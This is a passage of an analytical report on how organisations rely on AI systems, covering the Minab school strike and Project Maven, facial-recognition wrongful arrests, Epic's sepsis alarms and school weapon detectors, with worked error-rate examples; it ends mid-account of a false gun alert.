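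CNN's sources said that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of them said the reason was "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were repeated and included calls to re-verify the old intelligence. Another official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

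These accounts describe different kinds of failure. If a note about the school never reached the planners, they lacked information that someone else in the organisation had, like the doctor whose supplier withheld the figure for dark skin. If commanders saw a warning and went ahead, they chose to run the risk. Better software might prevent the first failure, but the second is a decision about how much time to spend on checking during a war. Both may have happened, at different levels of command.

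### The dispute about AI's part

Soon after the strike, critics blamed AI, but Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed human analysts. They said the base was a "deliberate target", meaning one the military selects in advance from intelligence and satellite images. Lawyers scrutinise such targets, and reviewers recheck them 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A reviewer who spots an anomaly can ask for computer vision to compare old and new images pixel by pixel, but it's unclear whether anyone did so in this case.

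Albergotti concludes that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a closer look at the images or an internet search might have revealed the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings. This conclusion is plausible, but it depends on someone giving the software recent images. An algorithm that uses the same outdated record as the analysts will reach the same wrong answer.

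Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. This does not necessarily contradict Albergotti's account, because software can recommend a site that people put on a list years before. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, we learn little from this about how carefully that person could check the target. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control when the software leaves so little time to intervene.

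Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) best explains the public evidence. It argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but carried it into decisions at great speed, with fewer opportunities to verify it. The first claim is well supported, but the second is harder to establish because nobody outside the Pentagon knows how much time reviewers spent on this target or how much they would have spent without Maven. The site had been on a list for years, so it could have been checked thoroughly at any point before the war.

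The missiles seem to have hit the site their planners chose, and there is no public evidence that an algorithm misclassified an image of the school as a barracks, so the strike was probably not an error of perception. Even perfect image recognition would have made no difference unless someone had run Maven on a recent image of the site. The system may have worked exactly as designed, as former officials told O'Connor of AI-supported systems in general. But the design itself could be at fault, for example if a target based on old data looked as reliable on the screen as one that an analyst had confirmed the day before.

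O'Connor summarises media reports that attribute the strike to "over-reliance on AI", outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. The phrase "over-reliance on AI" may be misleading, because the evidence points to reliance on a target list and on the people who were supposed to keep it up to date. Commanders who bypassed warnings need not have thought highly of the software, since they had a deadline and a procedure that allowed them to proceed.

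Several layers of review can also catch fewer errors than they appear to. Suppose three reviewers would each catch 80% of wrong targets. If their errors are independent, fewer than one wrong target in 100 gets past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%). If they all make the same errors because they rely on the same old record, as many as one in five can get through. The three reviews then amount to a single check, even though each reviewer may feel reassured that two others have approved the target.

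### Civilian deaths in Somalia

One strike can't show whether Maven makes civilian deaths more or less common. The only public attempt to compare periods with and without it covers Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's computer vision in December 2017. Airwars and The Intercept jointly published the analysis in November 2026, with The Intercept's version titled *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures needed to calculate deaths per strike.

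| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the first period had only 64 strikes, so chance could fairly easily produce a difference of that size.

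Maven's designers intended more strikes, since the programme aimed to find more targets and speed up attacks. But the rules also changed. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". Until then, American forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Looser rules alone could have led to both more strikes and more deaths per strike.

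The comparison is harder to interpret because the rules changed nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes 15 months of strict rules with nine of loose ones. A better test would compare only the nine months of loose rules with the period after December 2017, although they might include too few strikes to show a difference. It would also help to know which strikes used Maven, but the Pentagon rarely discloses this.

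Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reply to people who claim it did, but a real improvement might not show up in data like these. If Maven had prevented some deaths while the new rules caused many more, the totals could look as they do.

### Adding AI checks

In response to the Minab strike, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The Decoder reports that some targeting experts favour automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, so that software can flag anomalies for a person to examine.

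This is a reasonable use of the technology. Software can quickly compare thousands of sites with recent images and public maps, which is tedious for people, and the comparison brings in evidence that the old database lacks. To take an invented example, suppose 1% of 1,000 planned targets are really civilian, and a checker catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag about 60 sites, nine of them civilian. If each took an analyst two hours to resolve, fifteen analysts could finish the roughly 120 hours of work in a working day. For targets chosen in advance, they could do this before the war began.

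The check would miss one civilian site in this example, and reviewers might look less closely at a target that had passed it. A bigger weakness is that a flag helps only if somebody has to act on it. If CNN's sources are right, commanders bypassed warnings already in the databases because they were in a hurry. More accurate warnings would be harder to dismiss as noise, but a hurried commander could still bypass them. Central Command could require a named officer to resolve each flag before a strike on a pre-planned target, though this would delay some strikes.

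### Missing checks after strikes

Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, regardless of whether a human or a machine made the decision. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that simply copies current military tasks can speed up that kind of error. A military that doesn't assess the effects of operations involving AI can't know whether its tools are making things better or worse.

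The US military reviews its strikes through a procedure called battle damage assessment. The first two stages cover basic questions, such as whether a strike hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), study all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. The first two stages can give a misleading picture of a targeting system's reliability. If the intended target was a school, a missile that hits it can be recorded as a success unless someone checks what the building was.

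After Minab, the first two stages took less than a week and indicated that the US was responsible. The third had not begun by early July, Cohen reports, and his sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. They also said that Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used it to avoid mistakes. A US official, however, told CNN that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. The investigator submitted findings in April. In July, two dozen Democratic senators were still asking to see them, and Trump said he didn't think there could be a conclusive report.

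Analysts may also have learned that critical assessments can harm their careers. A year earlier, a third-stage review by the DIA had found that American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, which contradicted Trump. The review angered the White House and Hegseth, according to CNN. The agency's director later lost his job. When an organisation punishes people for reporting bad news, they report less of it, and its leaders can easily mistake the lack of bad news for a good record.

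Independent analysts could estimate how reliable the system is by examining a random sample of the 13,000 targets. If they checked 300 and found no wrong ones, the military could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%, though up to 130 targets could still have been mistakes. Investigating only the strikes that cause an outcry would miss the many mistakes that kill people whom no journalist can trace. To learn whether Maven helps, the analysts would also have to compare strikes that used it with similar strikes that did not, so the military would need to record which strikes used it.

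## Police use of facial recognition

Police forces use facial recognition to identify people in photographs, often stills from security cameras. The software may pick out the wrong person even when every record is correct, whereas officials blamed the Minab strike on out-of-date records.

### How a search works

An officer submits a picture, called the probe image, of an unknown person. The software converts the face into a template, a set of numbers that should be similar for any two pictures of the same person. It compares this template with that of every face in a database of, for example, driving licence photographs or mugshots, and ranks the results by similarity.

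The operator can limit how many of the top matches the software returns and can set a threshold score that a photograph must reach, as the UK's National Physical Laboratory explains in a test of one police system (NPL (2025)). American police systems typically return a list of candidates. The New York police's list had 200 or more, according to an affidavit published by NACDL (2019), an association of criminal defence lawyers.

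Without a similarity threshold, facial recognition software always ranks somebody first, because one face in the database must be the most similar to the probe image even if the right person isn't there. Suppose police run 1,000 searches, the right person is in the database for 400 of them, and the software ranks that person first in 99.8% of those 400. Although the algorithm is nearly perfect, it will rank the right person first in 399 searches and somebody else first in 601.

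A similarity threshold allows the software to return no match, but more false matches pass it as the database grows. Suppose photographs of two different people have a one in ten million chance of passing the threshold. If the right person is missing from a database of a million faces, a search will produce a false match about 10% of the time. The database used in the best-known wrongful arrest, that of Robert Williams in Detroit, held 49 million photographs, according to Criminal Legal News. At that size, the same threshold would let through about five false matches per search. A stricter threshold would remove most of them but also reject more correct matches.

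When a face is dark, blurred or turned away, the right person's match score falls towards those of strangers, and no threshold separates the two well.

### Official tests and police photographs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known independent tests of these algorithms. NIST (2021) measures two error rates. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for a person in the database that miss them. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for a person not in the database that return somebody. In what NIST calls investigation mode, the threshold is zero, so every search returns somebody and only the false negative rate is informative.

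That first rate is now very low for good photographs. In 2018 NIST reported that the best algorithms had error rates below 0.2% when searching good-quality portraits against 12 million people. By 2023 the share of such searches that failed to rank the right person first was approaching 0.1%, according to a NIST report quoted in *Face Quality As a Gate for Launching Forensic Searches* (King, 2023). In August 2026 the manufacturer IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in NIST's latest mugshot tests, which also used 12 million people. It said it had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, but gave no error rates. A 40% cut from a rate of 0.1% would prevent four errors in 10,000 searches.

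The evidence on demographic differences is less consistent. The *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed for Williams in his lawsuit against Detroit, cites a 2019 NIST study. In that study, false positives were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans, with differences of up to a hundredfold between countries. In a 2021 report on travel, however, NIST found that the more accurate algorithms made so few errors that differences by sex and race were insignificant. These results can both be right because the algorithms and uses differed. IDEMIA now claims a top-tier result for fairness in false positives. A police force therefore needs figures for the algorithm it has bought, at the threshold it uses.

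Police also need accuracy figures for the kind of photographs they have. The 2019 study used no surveillance video, and NIST warned in 2021 that accuracy in use could differ from its estimates because of cameras and surroundings. NIST's 2018 report had found that in at least 10% of images, ageing or poor quality made correct matches indistinguishable from false ones.

James Craig, Detroit's police chief at the time of the Williams case, said that if his officers used the technology by itself, "96 percent of the time it would misidentify". His informal estimate doesn't contradict NIST's 0.1%. NIST measures how often an algorithm misses a person whose good portrait is in the database. Craig was estimating how often police would name the wrong person if they accepted the result without further investigation, including when the image was bad or the culprit was not in the database. A detective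 who had heard only NIST's figure would trust a match far too much.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

On 2 October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. He spent two minutes inside, wearing a baseball cap, and the cameras never caught his face clearly. A sales assistant talked to him face to face for about 25 seconds. The following account is largely Williams's side of the case, as set out in the complaint.

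The police did nothing for five months. In March 2019 a detective sent a still from the video to the Michigan State Police, who ran the search and returned a report that named Williams. The software had matched the still to his expired driving licence. The state also had a newer licence photograph of him, but the software did not return it as a likely match. The report left out the similarity score and the other candidates, and Detroit's police did not ask for them. It carried a notice in capital letters that the result was an investigative lead only and not probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

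Another detective took over in May. He tried to show photographs to people who had been in the shop, but the company did not want to make its employees appear in court. In July he turned to a loss-prevention contractor who had seen the thief only in the same poor footage. The police had told her about the facial recognition match. She compared six licence photographs with a still from the video while the detective stood nearby, and she picked Williams.

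The detective wrote his warrant request the same day. It stated that facial recognition "came back with a hit" and that the contractor had identified Williams, but omitted that she had never seen the thief and that the image was blurred. A sergeant from the timekeeping office, who had no investigative experience, approved it. Prosecutors and a magistrate then approved it without having received the video.

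Police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Nobody had checked where he was during the theft, when he was driving home from work outside Detroit. The department had barred facial recognition in non-violent theft cases since the previous September, but it did not apply the rule to searches it had already run. Detroit settled the lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000, as White reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024).

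It is hard to tell how much the detective trusted the software. Craig called the investigation "clearly sloppy", and a detective who just wanted to close an old case might have done the same with a weak tip from an informant. But the detective's warrant request presented the result with more confidence than the state police had. They had sent a lead with a warning attached, but the sergeant, the prosecutors and the magistrate read about a hit and an identification.

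### Other wrongful arrests

The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* calls Williams's case the first publicly reported wrongful arrest from a false face match. By June 2026 there had been more than a dozen in the United States, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. The true number is probably higher, because a suspect may never learn that police ran a facial recognition search. The ACLU of Ohio reports that police in a Cleveland murder case hid their reliance on facial recognition from the judge who issued a search warrant.

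In January 2025 the Washington Post published an investigation of how often police rely on facial recognition matches without doing other detective work. Its reporters examined records from 23 departments that kept them in detail, according to an extract on Slashdot. Fifteen departments, in 12 states, had arrested people identified by the software even though no independent evidence connected them to the crime. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) reports that in most of these cases officers also failed to gather basic information such as alibis, and ignored contradictory evidence. One man, Christopher Gatlin, could not pay a $75,000 bond and needed more than two years to clear his name. The 23 departments were not a random sample, so the Post's result does not mean that two-thirds of American forces do this, but it does show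 that Detroit was not an isolated case.

Several more cases became public in 2026:

- A Tennessee woman sued North Dakota police after six months in jail. Her complaint alleges that they treated a match as probable cause without corroboration, according to McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. She is asking for $10 million, The Korea Daily's *AI facial recognition* (2026) reports.
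- A North Carolina man spent more than 50 days in jail over a crime in Jacksonville, Florida, according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026).
- Police in Jacksonville Beach accused a man named Dillon, who lived in Fort Myers, of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the warrant application left out the poor quality of the probe image. It also allegedly left out licence plate data indicating that his vehicles had not been in the county at the time.

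In November, a judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Alain Vizcay Osorio's wrongful-arrest lawsuit over a face recognition match, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. A detective had arrested Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. The judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and no court has yet decided the facts.

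That case shows how people can misread a list of candidates. The software matched the bank's image to two different men, Osorio and the owner of a Facebook profile, according to *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026). At least one match had to be wrong, so the detective had a reason to doubt the output.

### How a stated match changes people's judgement

Many forces expect an officer or analyst to compare the two faces before acting on a match. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested how well people do this when they already know the software's answer. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland 12 pairs of similar-looking faces and excluded 33 people who failed a simple check with celebrity photographs. The rest rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from "absolutely certain" that the faces belonged to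 different people to "absolutely certain" that they belonged to the same person.

Howard and colleagues showed volunteers pairs of faces. A control group saw only the faces, while the others saw each pair labelled "same" or "different", supposedly by a computer or another person. Half of these volunteers saw a given pair labelled "same" and the other half saw it labelled "different", so the labels were no better than guesses.

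| Label | Different people judged the same | Same person judged the same | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 75% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 73% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 75% |

The labels changed how much similarity people required before calling two faces the same, but did not measurably reduce their ability to tell faces apart. The average rating differed by 0.39 points between the two labels. Howard and colleagues found a shift of a full step in the middle of the scale, enough to turn "not sure" into "somewhat certain this is the same person".

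More volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify faces (18%) than a computer's (8%), yet human and computer labels influenced them about equally. Here too, stated trust was a poor guide to reliance.

A "same person" label had a modest effect, adding six false matches per 100 pairs of different people. The 19 that people made without any label are a bigger problem. Howard and colleagues had used an algorithm to select pairs that were hard to tell apart, and a database search also produces lookalikes. So an officer who didn't know the system had matched two faces could still easily confirm a wrong match. However, the volunteers were members of the public with nothing at stake, and a trained examiner with weeks to study the images might do much better.

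Having a person check a facial recognition system's decisions can make them less accurate. *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) found that people matched faces better with a simulated system's help than alone, but consistently worse than the system by itself. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs that people usually find easy.

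### Why "a lead only" can fail

Florence, Kentucky, where police arrested Osorio, already had a policy that a match was only a lead, according to his complaint. The Williams report carried a notice to the same effect. Such rules forbid an arrest on the match alone, but a detective can comply by running a photo line-up, which may add very little evidence.

A witness's identification of a suspect is weaker evidence if facial recognition software found him, because the software selects people who look like the culprit. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the other evidence gives a 25% chance that a suspect is guilty, and that a witness would pick him 70% of the time if he were. If police had found him through a tip unrelated to his looks, she might pick him only 10% of the time if he were innocent, so her choice would raise the chance of guilt to 70%. If software had selected him from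 millions of people, she might pick him half the time even if he were innocent, so her choice would raise the chance of guilt to only about 32%. This reasoning supports the argument in ACLU (2024), a brief for another case, that an identification based solely on a search result is "inherently suggestive".

The contractor in the Williams case added even less than such a witness, because she compared his photograph with the same footage the software had searched. The magistrate saw two pieces of evidence, but the second largely repeated the first. Reviewers of a military target have the same problem when they all rely on the same old record.

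After the arrest, Detroit's police introduced a policy requiring three independent sign-offs before an investigator can use a match, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Facial recognition false arrest of man by Detroit police wins settlement*. This should catch careless mistakes, but a close resemblance between two faces may fool all three reviewers. Howard and colleagues suggest that the same facial features may mislead both people and algorithms, which would make some of the software's errors hard for reviewers to spot.

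The 2024 settlement addresses the problem more directly. It bars Detroit's police from arresting anyone on a match alone or on a line-up that directly follows one, according to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*. Officers need independent, reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime before they can hold a line-up. Examiners must also tell detectives, courts and lawyers what made a search less reliable, according to ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*. A court can enforce the agreement for four years.

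Good corroboration is evidence that could have cleared the suspect regardless of his appearance, such as his phone's location, fingerprints from the scene or his working hours. A call to Williams's employer might have ended the case. But if the only evidence of a robbery is a video and a victim's memory, Detroit's police may have a correct match that the rule does not permit them to act on.

Other places are adopting parts of this approach. ID Tech reports that a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) holds that a search does not by itself establish probable cause, which is essentially the rule Florence already had. King, who was also an expert witness in the Williams lawsuit, proposes that police check image quality before they run a search, particularly for minor crimes.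 That check would probably have stopped the search that led to Williams.

### The case for police use

Even a lead that is usually wrong can be useful. Suppose Craig's estimate is literally true and 96 of every 100 matches are wrong. If an officer can confirm or rule out each match in an hour, the force finds four culprits in 100 hours, or one for every 25 hours of work. That is an excellent use of time for a murder with no other leads. Using the matches is a bad idea only if officers don't check them, so Craig could consistently use software he considered inaccurate.

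People also often make mistakes with unfamiliar faces. Howard and colleagues note that human error rates in such tasks exceed 10%, while the best algorithms rival trained forensic examiners. In the Cleveland case, police searched a suspect's home after a face search and found evidence that led prosecutors to charge him with murder. The trial judge suppressed that evidence because the warrant was invalid, and prosecutors appealed. If the man is guilty, concealing the face search may have helped him more than honestly disclosing a weak match would have.

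A count of crimes solved with facial recognition could overstate how much police gain from it, because officers might have solved some of them anyway. A dozen wrongful arrests are known, but estimating how much harm the technology does also requires the number of searches and of undiscovered mistakes.

Researchers can answer narrower questions with independent tests. The National Physical Laboratory's 2025 reports examine how accuracy varies between demographic groups in the searches that British police run after a crime. One of them, NPL (2025), also covers searches in which an officer photographs someone with a mobile device and gets possible matches almost immediately. Such tests are valuable because the laboratory knows who is in each photograph and did not make the software.

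Their results don't carry over to live facial recognition, in which cameras compare everyone who walks past with a watchlist. Almost all of those people aren't on it, which means many of the alerts may be false, as with the weapon detector. But an officer can stop the person and ask for identification within minutes, whereas Williams learned of his match ten months later, when the police came to arrest him. The harm from a false alert then depends on whether the officer believes the person or the alert, which a laboratory test of the software can't measure.

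Detroit's settlement requires an audit of every case since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. If the auditors can establish which of those suspects were innocent, they can calculate an error rate for the whole process, including the decisions of detectives and magistrates. That rate would still exclude searches that never led to a warrant, and so would omit many of the wrong matches that officers correctly rejected.

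## Trust based on makers' accuracy claims: a sepsis alarm and school weapon detectors

Most organisations buy an AI system before anyone has measured its error rate on their own cases. They judge its maturity from indirect evidence, such as the maker's figures, the number of other buyers, a certificate, or experience with the company's other software. American hospitals commonly adopt alarms for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, without testing them on their own patients. School districts that buy weapon detectors also rely heavily on the makers' claims.

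### Cues that buyers rely on

Omnilert, a Virginia company whose software looks for guns in security-camera footage, offers buyers several of these cues at once. It calls the software's accuracy "unmatched in the industry" and attributes it to training on real camera footage. SHRM's *Sarasota County Schools Selects Omnilert Gun Detect*, a company announcement, reports that a Florida district chose the product after a successful year in one high school. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Omnilert's AI gun detection receives full SAFETY Act designation*, the chief executive describes the federal designation, under a law that limits a maker's legal liability after a terrorist attack, as "another validation of its reliability and effectiveness". A head teacher could read all of this and still not know how many false alarms to expect from her own cameras.

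Other organisations' purchases are weak evidence that a product works if those organisations copied one another. Suppose that a product is as likely to be good as bad, and that a hospital's own trial gives the right verdict 70% of the time. If three hospitals run separate trials and all approve the product, the chance that it is good rises to 93%. If one hospital approves it after a trial and 700 others buy it without testing it, the maker can advertise 701 customers, but the chance that the product is good is still only 70%.

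A certificate helps buyers only if it is genuine and covers the task they need done. Evolv, which makes walk-through scanners for schools and stadiums, claimed that the UK government had tested and approved its technology. The BBC reported that this was untrue, according to Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims*.

Bundling can also discourage scrutiny. Many American hospitals keep their patient records in software made by Epic Systems, which released a sepsis model for use with those records in 2018. A hospital that already trusted Epic with its records did not have to find a new supplier, so it had less occasion to ask the questions it would ask a new one. But good record-keeping software is little evidence that its maker can build an accurate sepsis model.

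### The first Epic sepsis model

The Epic sepsis model gives each patient a score, and each hospital chooses the score at which the model alerts staff. Early warning matters because each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, and the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that more than half of all US hospitals use it.

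Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

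If the hospital had sent an alert at a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model would have flagged 18% of all patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports these figures. McKnight's Senior Living gives the number of sepsis cases as 2,552, so the model would have caught about 850 of them while flagging roughly 6,900 patients. About one in eight flagged patients would have had sepsis, compared with one in 15 patients overall, so an alert would have less than doubled the likelihood of sepsis.

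### The dispute over how to judge it

Epic replied that the model was meant to find patients who are hard to recognise and whom clinicians might otherwise miss, and that hospitals needed to tune it before use. Finding such patients is a reasonable standard, since an alarm adds little when a doctor has already seen the problem. But the model did not do well by that standard in Michigan. Only 7% of the sepsis patients, about 180 people, were patients whom it flagged and whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time. An alert might have saved some of them, but staff would have had to assess nearly 40 flagged patients to find each of the 180.

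The two sides also counted sepsis differently. One of the study's authors said in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not meaningful to patients. Hospitals assign these codes for payment, and they are a poor record of when an illness began.

The timing matters because the first model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at noon, the patient's score may rise at one o'clock. A test that counts this as a successful prediction will make the model look accurate, although the model has only detected that the doctor was already worried. Epic's figure and the Michigan figure could therefore both be honest calculations. A buyer who wanted earlier treatment needed a figure that excluded late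 warnings, but could not tell from an AUC alone whether it excluded them.

The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals, so the Michigan result did not apply to all of them. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of the first model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse at the hospitals that probably had the most to gain from a good alarm, those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses at once.

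### The second version

In November 2022, Epic released a new version that each hospital can train further on data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. At each site, they set the score that triggers an alert so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

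| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Alert score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

This time the researchers' results supported the maker's claims. Epic had told them in a video meeting that its own tests gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and only Michigan's AUC was below that range, by 0.01. The new model beat the old one at every site. It also gave useful warning in the cases it caught, typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first acted as if they suspected sepsis.

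A nurse still cannot tell from the AUC how often an alert will be right. MetroHealth had the highest AUC of the four, but a flagged patient there was less likely to have sepsis than one in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The score that triggered an alert varied even more. If Michigan had used Emory's setting of 37 instead of 14, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. A hospital that copies a successful neighbour may therefore get worse results from the same product.

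The model also can't make accurate predictions during a patient's first hour unless the results of a standard blood test are available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. The 60% figure covers only the remaining cases, so the alarm would have given useful warning in about 42% of all cases.

Wong and colleagues note other limits of the study. All four sites had trained the model on local data, so the results do not apply to a hospital that skips this step. The study counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered tests and antibiotics, so it left out untreated cases. An alert could also prompt doctors to place these orders, which would then count as evidence of sepsis and make the model look more accurate than it was. The sepsis rate did not rise after the hospitals switched models, which suggests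 this effect was small.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one, four years after the Michigan study. Some may have tested it and found that it worked for them, but an independent evaluation evidently does not make buyers replace a system they have already built into their routines.

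### TREWS and the importance of a prompt response

None of these tests shows whether a sepsis alarm saves lives. A prospective study by Adams, Henry and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2022, provides better evidence on that for another system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the researchers focused on 6,877 sepsis patients for whom it raised an alert before anyone had started antibiotics. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, they found that the risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

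The comparison was not randomised. Clinicians may confirm an alert quickly when the signs are obvious or the ward is quiet, and patients might do better in those circumstances anyway. Some of the researchers also had a financial interest in TREWS. But the result fits what doctors know about early treatment, and the comparison measures the alarm and the response together, which is what a hospital needs to know about.

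TREWS may also have received more attention than other alarms because its alerts were useful often enough to keep clinicians looking. In a companion study, Henry, Adams and colleagues reported that clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those. Clinicians who had dealt with an alert before were more likely to respond to the next one. Wong and colleagues say that Epic's new model generally has a lower AUC than TREWS, though the developers of the two systems tested them on different patients.

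### Evolv's scanners

Buyers of school weapon detectors have less evidence of accuracy than hospitals do, because weapons are so rare that a school can use a scanner for years without learning how many it misses. In late 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, took action against Evolv, alleging that the company had deceptively advertised its scanners as able to detect all weapons. Evolv had also claimed that the scanners ignored harmless items, were more accurate than metal detectors and cut staffing costs by 70%, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*.

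The FTC said that the scanners had missed weapons in several schools while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. In 2022 a scanner missed a seven-inch knife, and a pupil was later stabbed with it. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the FTC dismissed the label "weapons detection" as marketing in its complaint because the scanners detect only metal.

In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to find more knives. According to Government Technology, the company warned that the setting would still miss some knives, would cause more false alarms and might require extra staff. If the setting doubled the alarms, staff would have to search twice as many bags, and the promised saving could easily disappear.

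Evolv settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The settlement bars it from making false claims about its products and lets some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Many kept their contracts, according to *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* by Hunterbrook Media, whose affiliated investment fund owned Evolv shares. One safety director said "this is about saving kids". A scanner that misses some knives may still find others and deter some pupils from bringing one. That is a good reason to screen bags, but the FTC's complaint raised the narrower question of whether Evolv's scanners did this any better than ordinary metal detectors.

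### A false alarm at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County in Maryland began using Omnilert's software in 2023 and had it in all its schools by spring 2024. When the software detects a possible gun, Omnilert's staff look at the image and decide whether to pass it on. The district's safety office then either cancels the alert or confirms it and calls the police. Principals and others get the messages only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

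On 20 October 2025 a 16-year-old who had been eating Doritos was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. According to a lawsuit described in *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), Omnilert's software flagged an object in his hand and put the probability that it was a gun at 90%. Omnilert's staff forwarded the image, and the district received the alert at 7.04 p.m.

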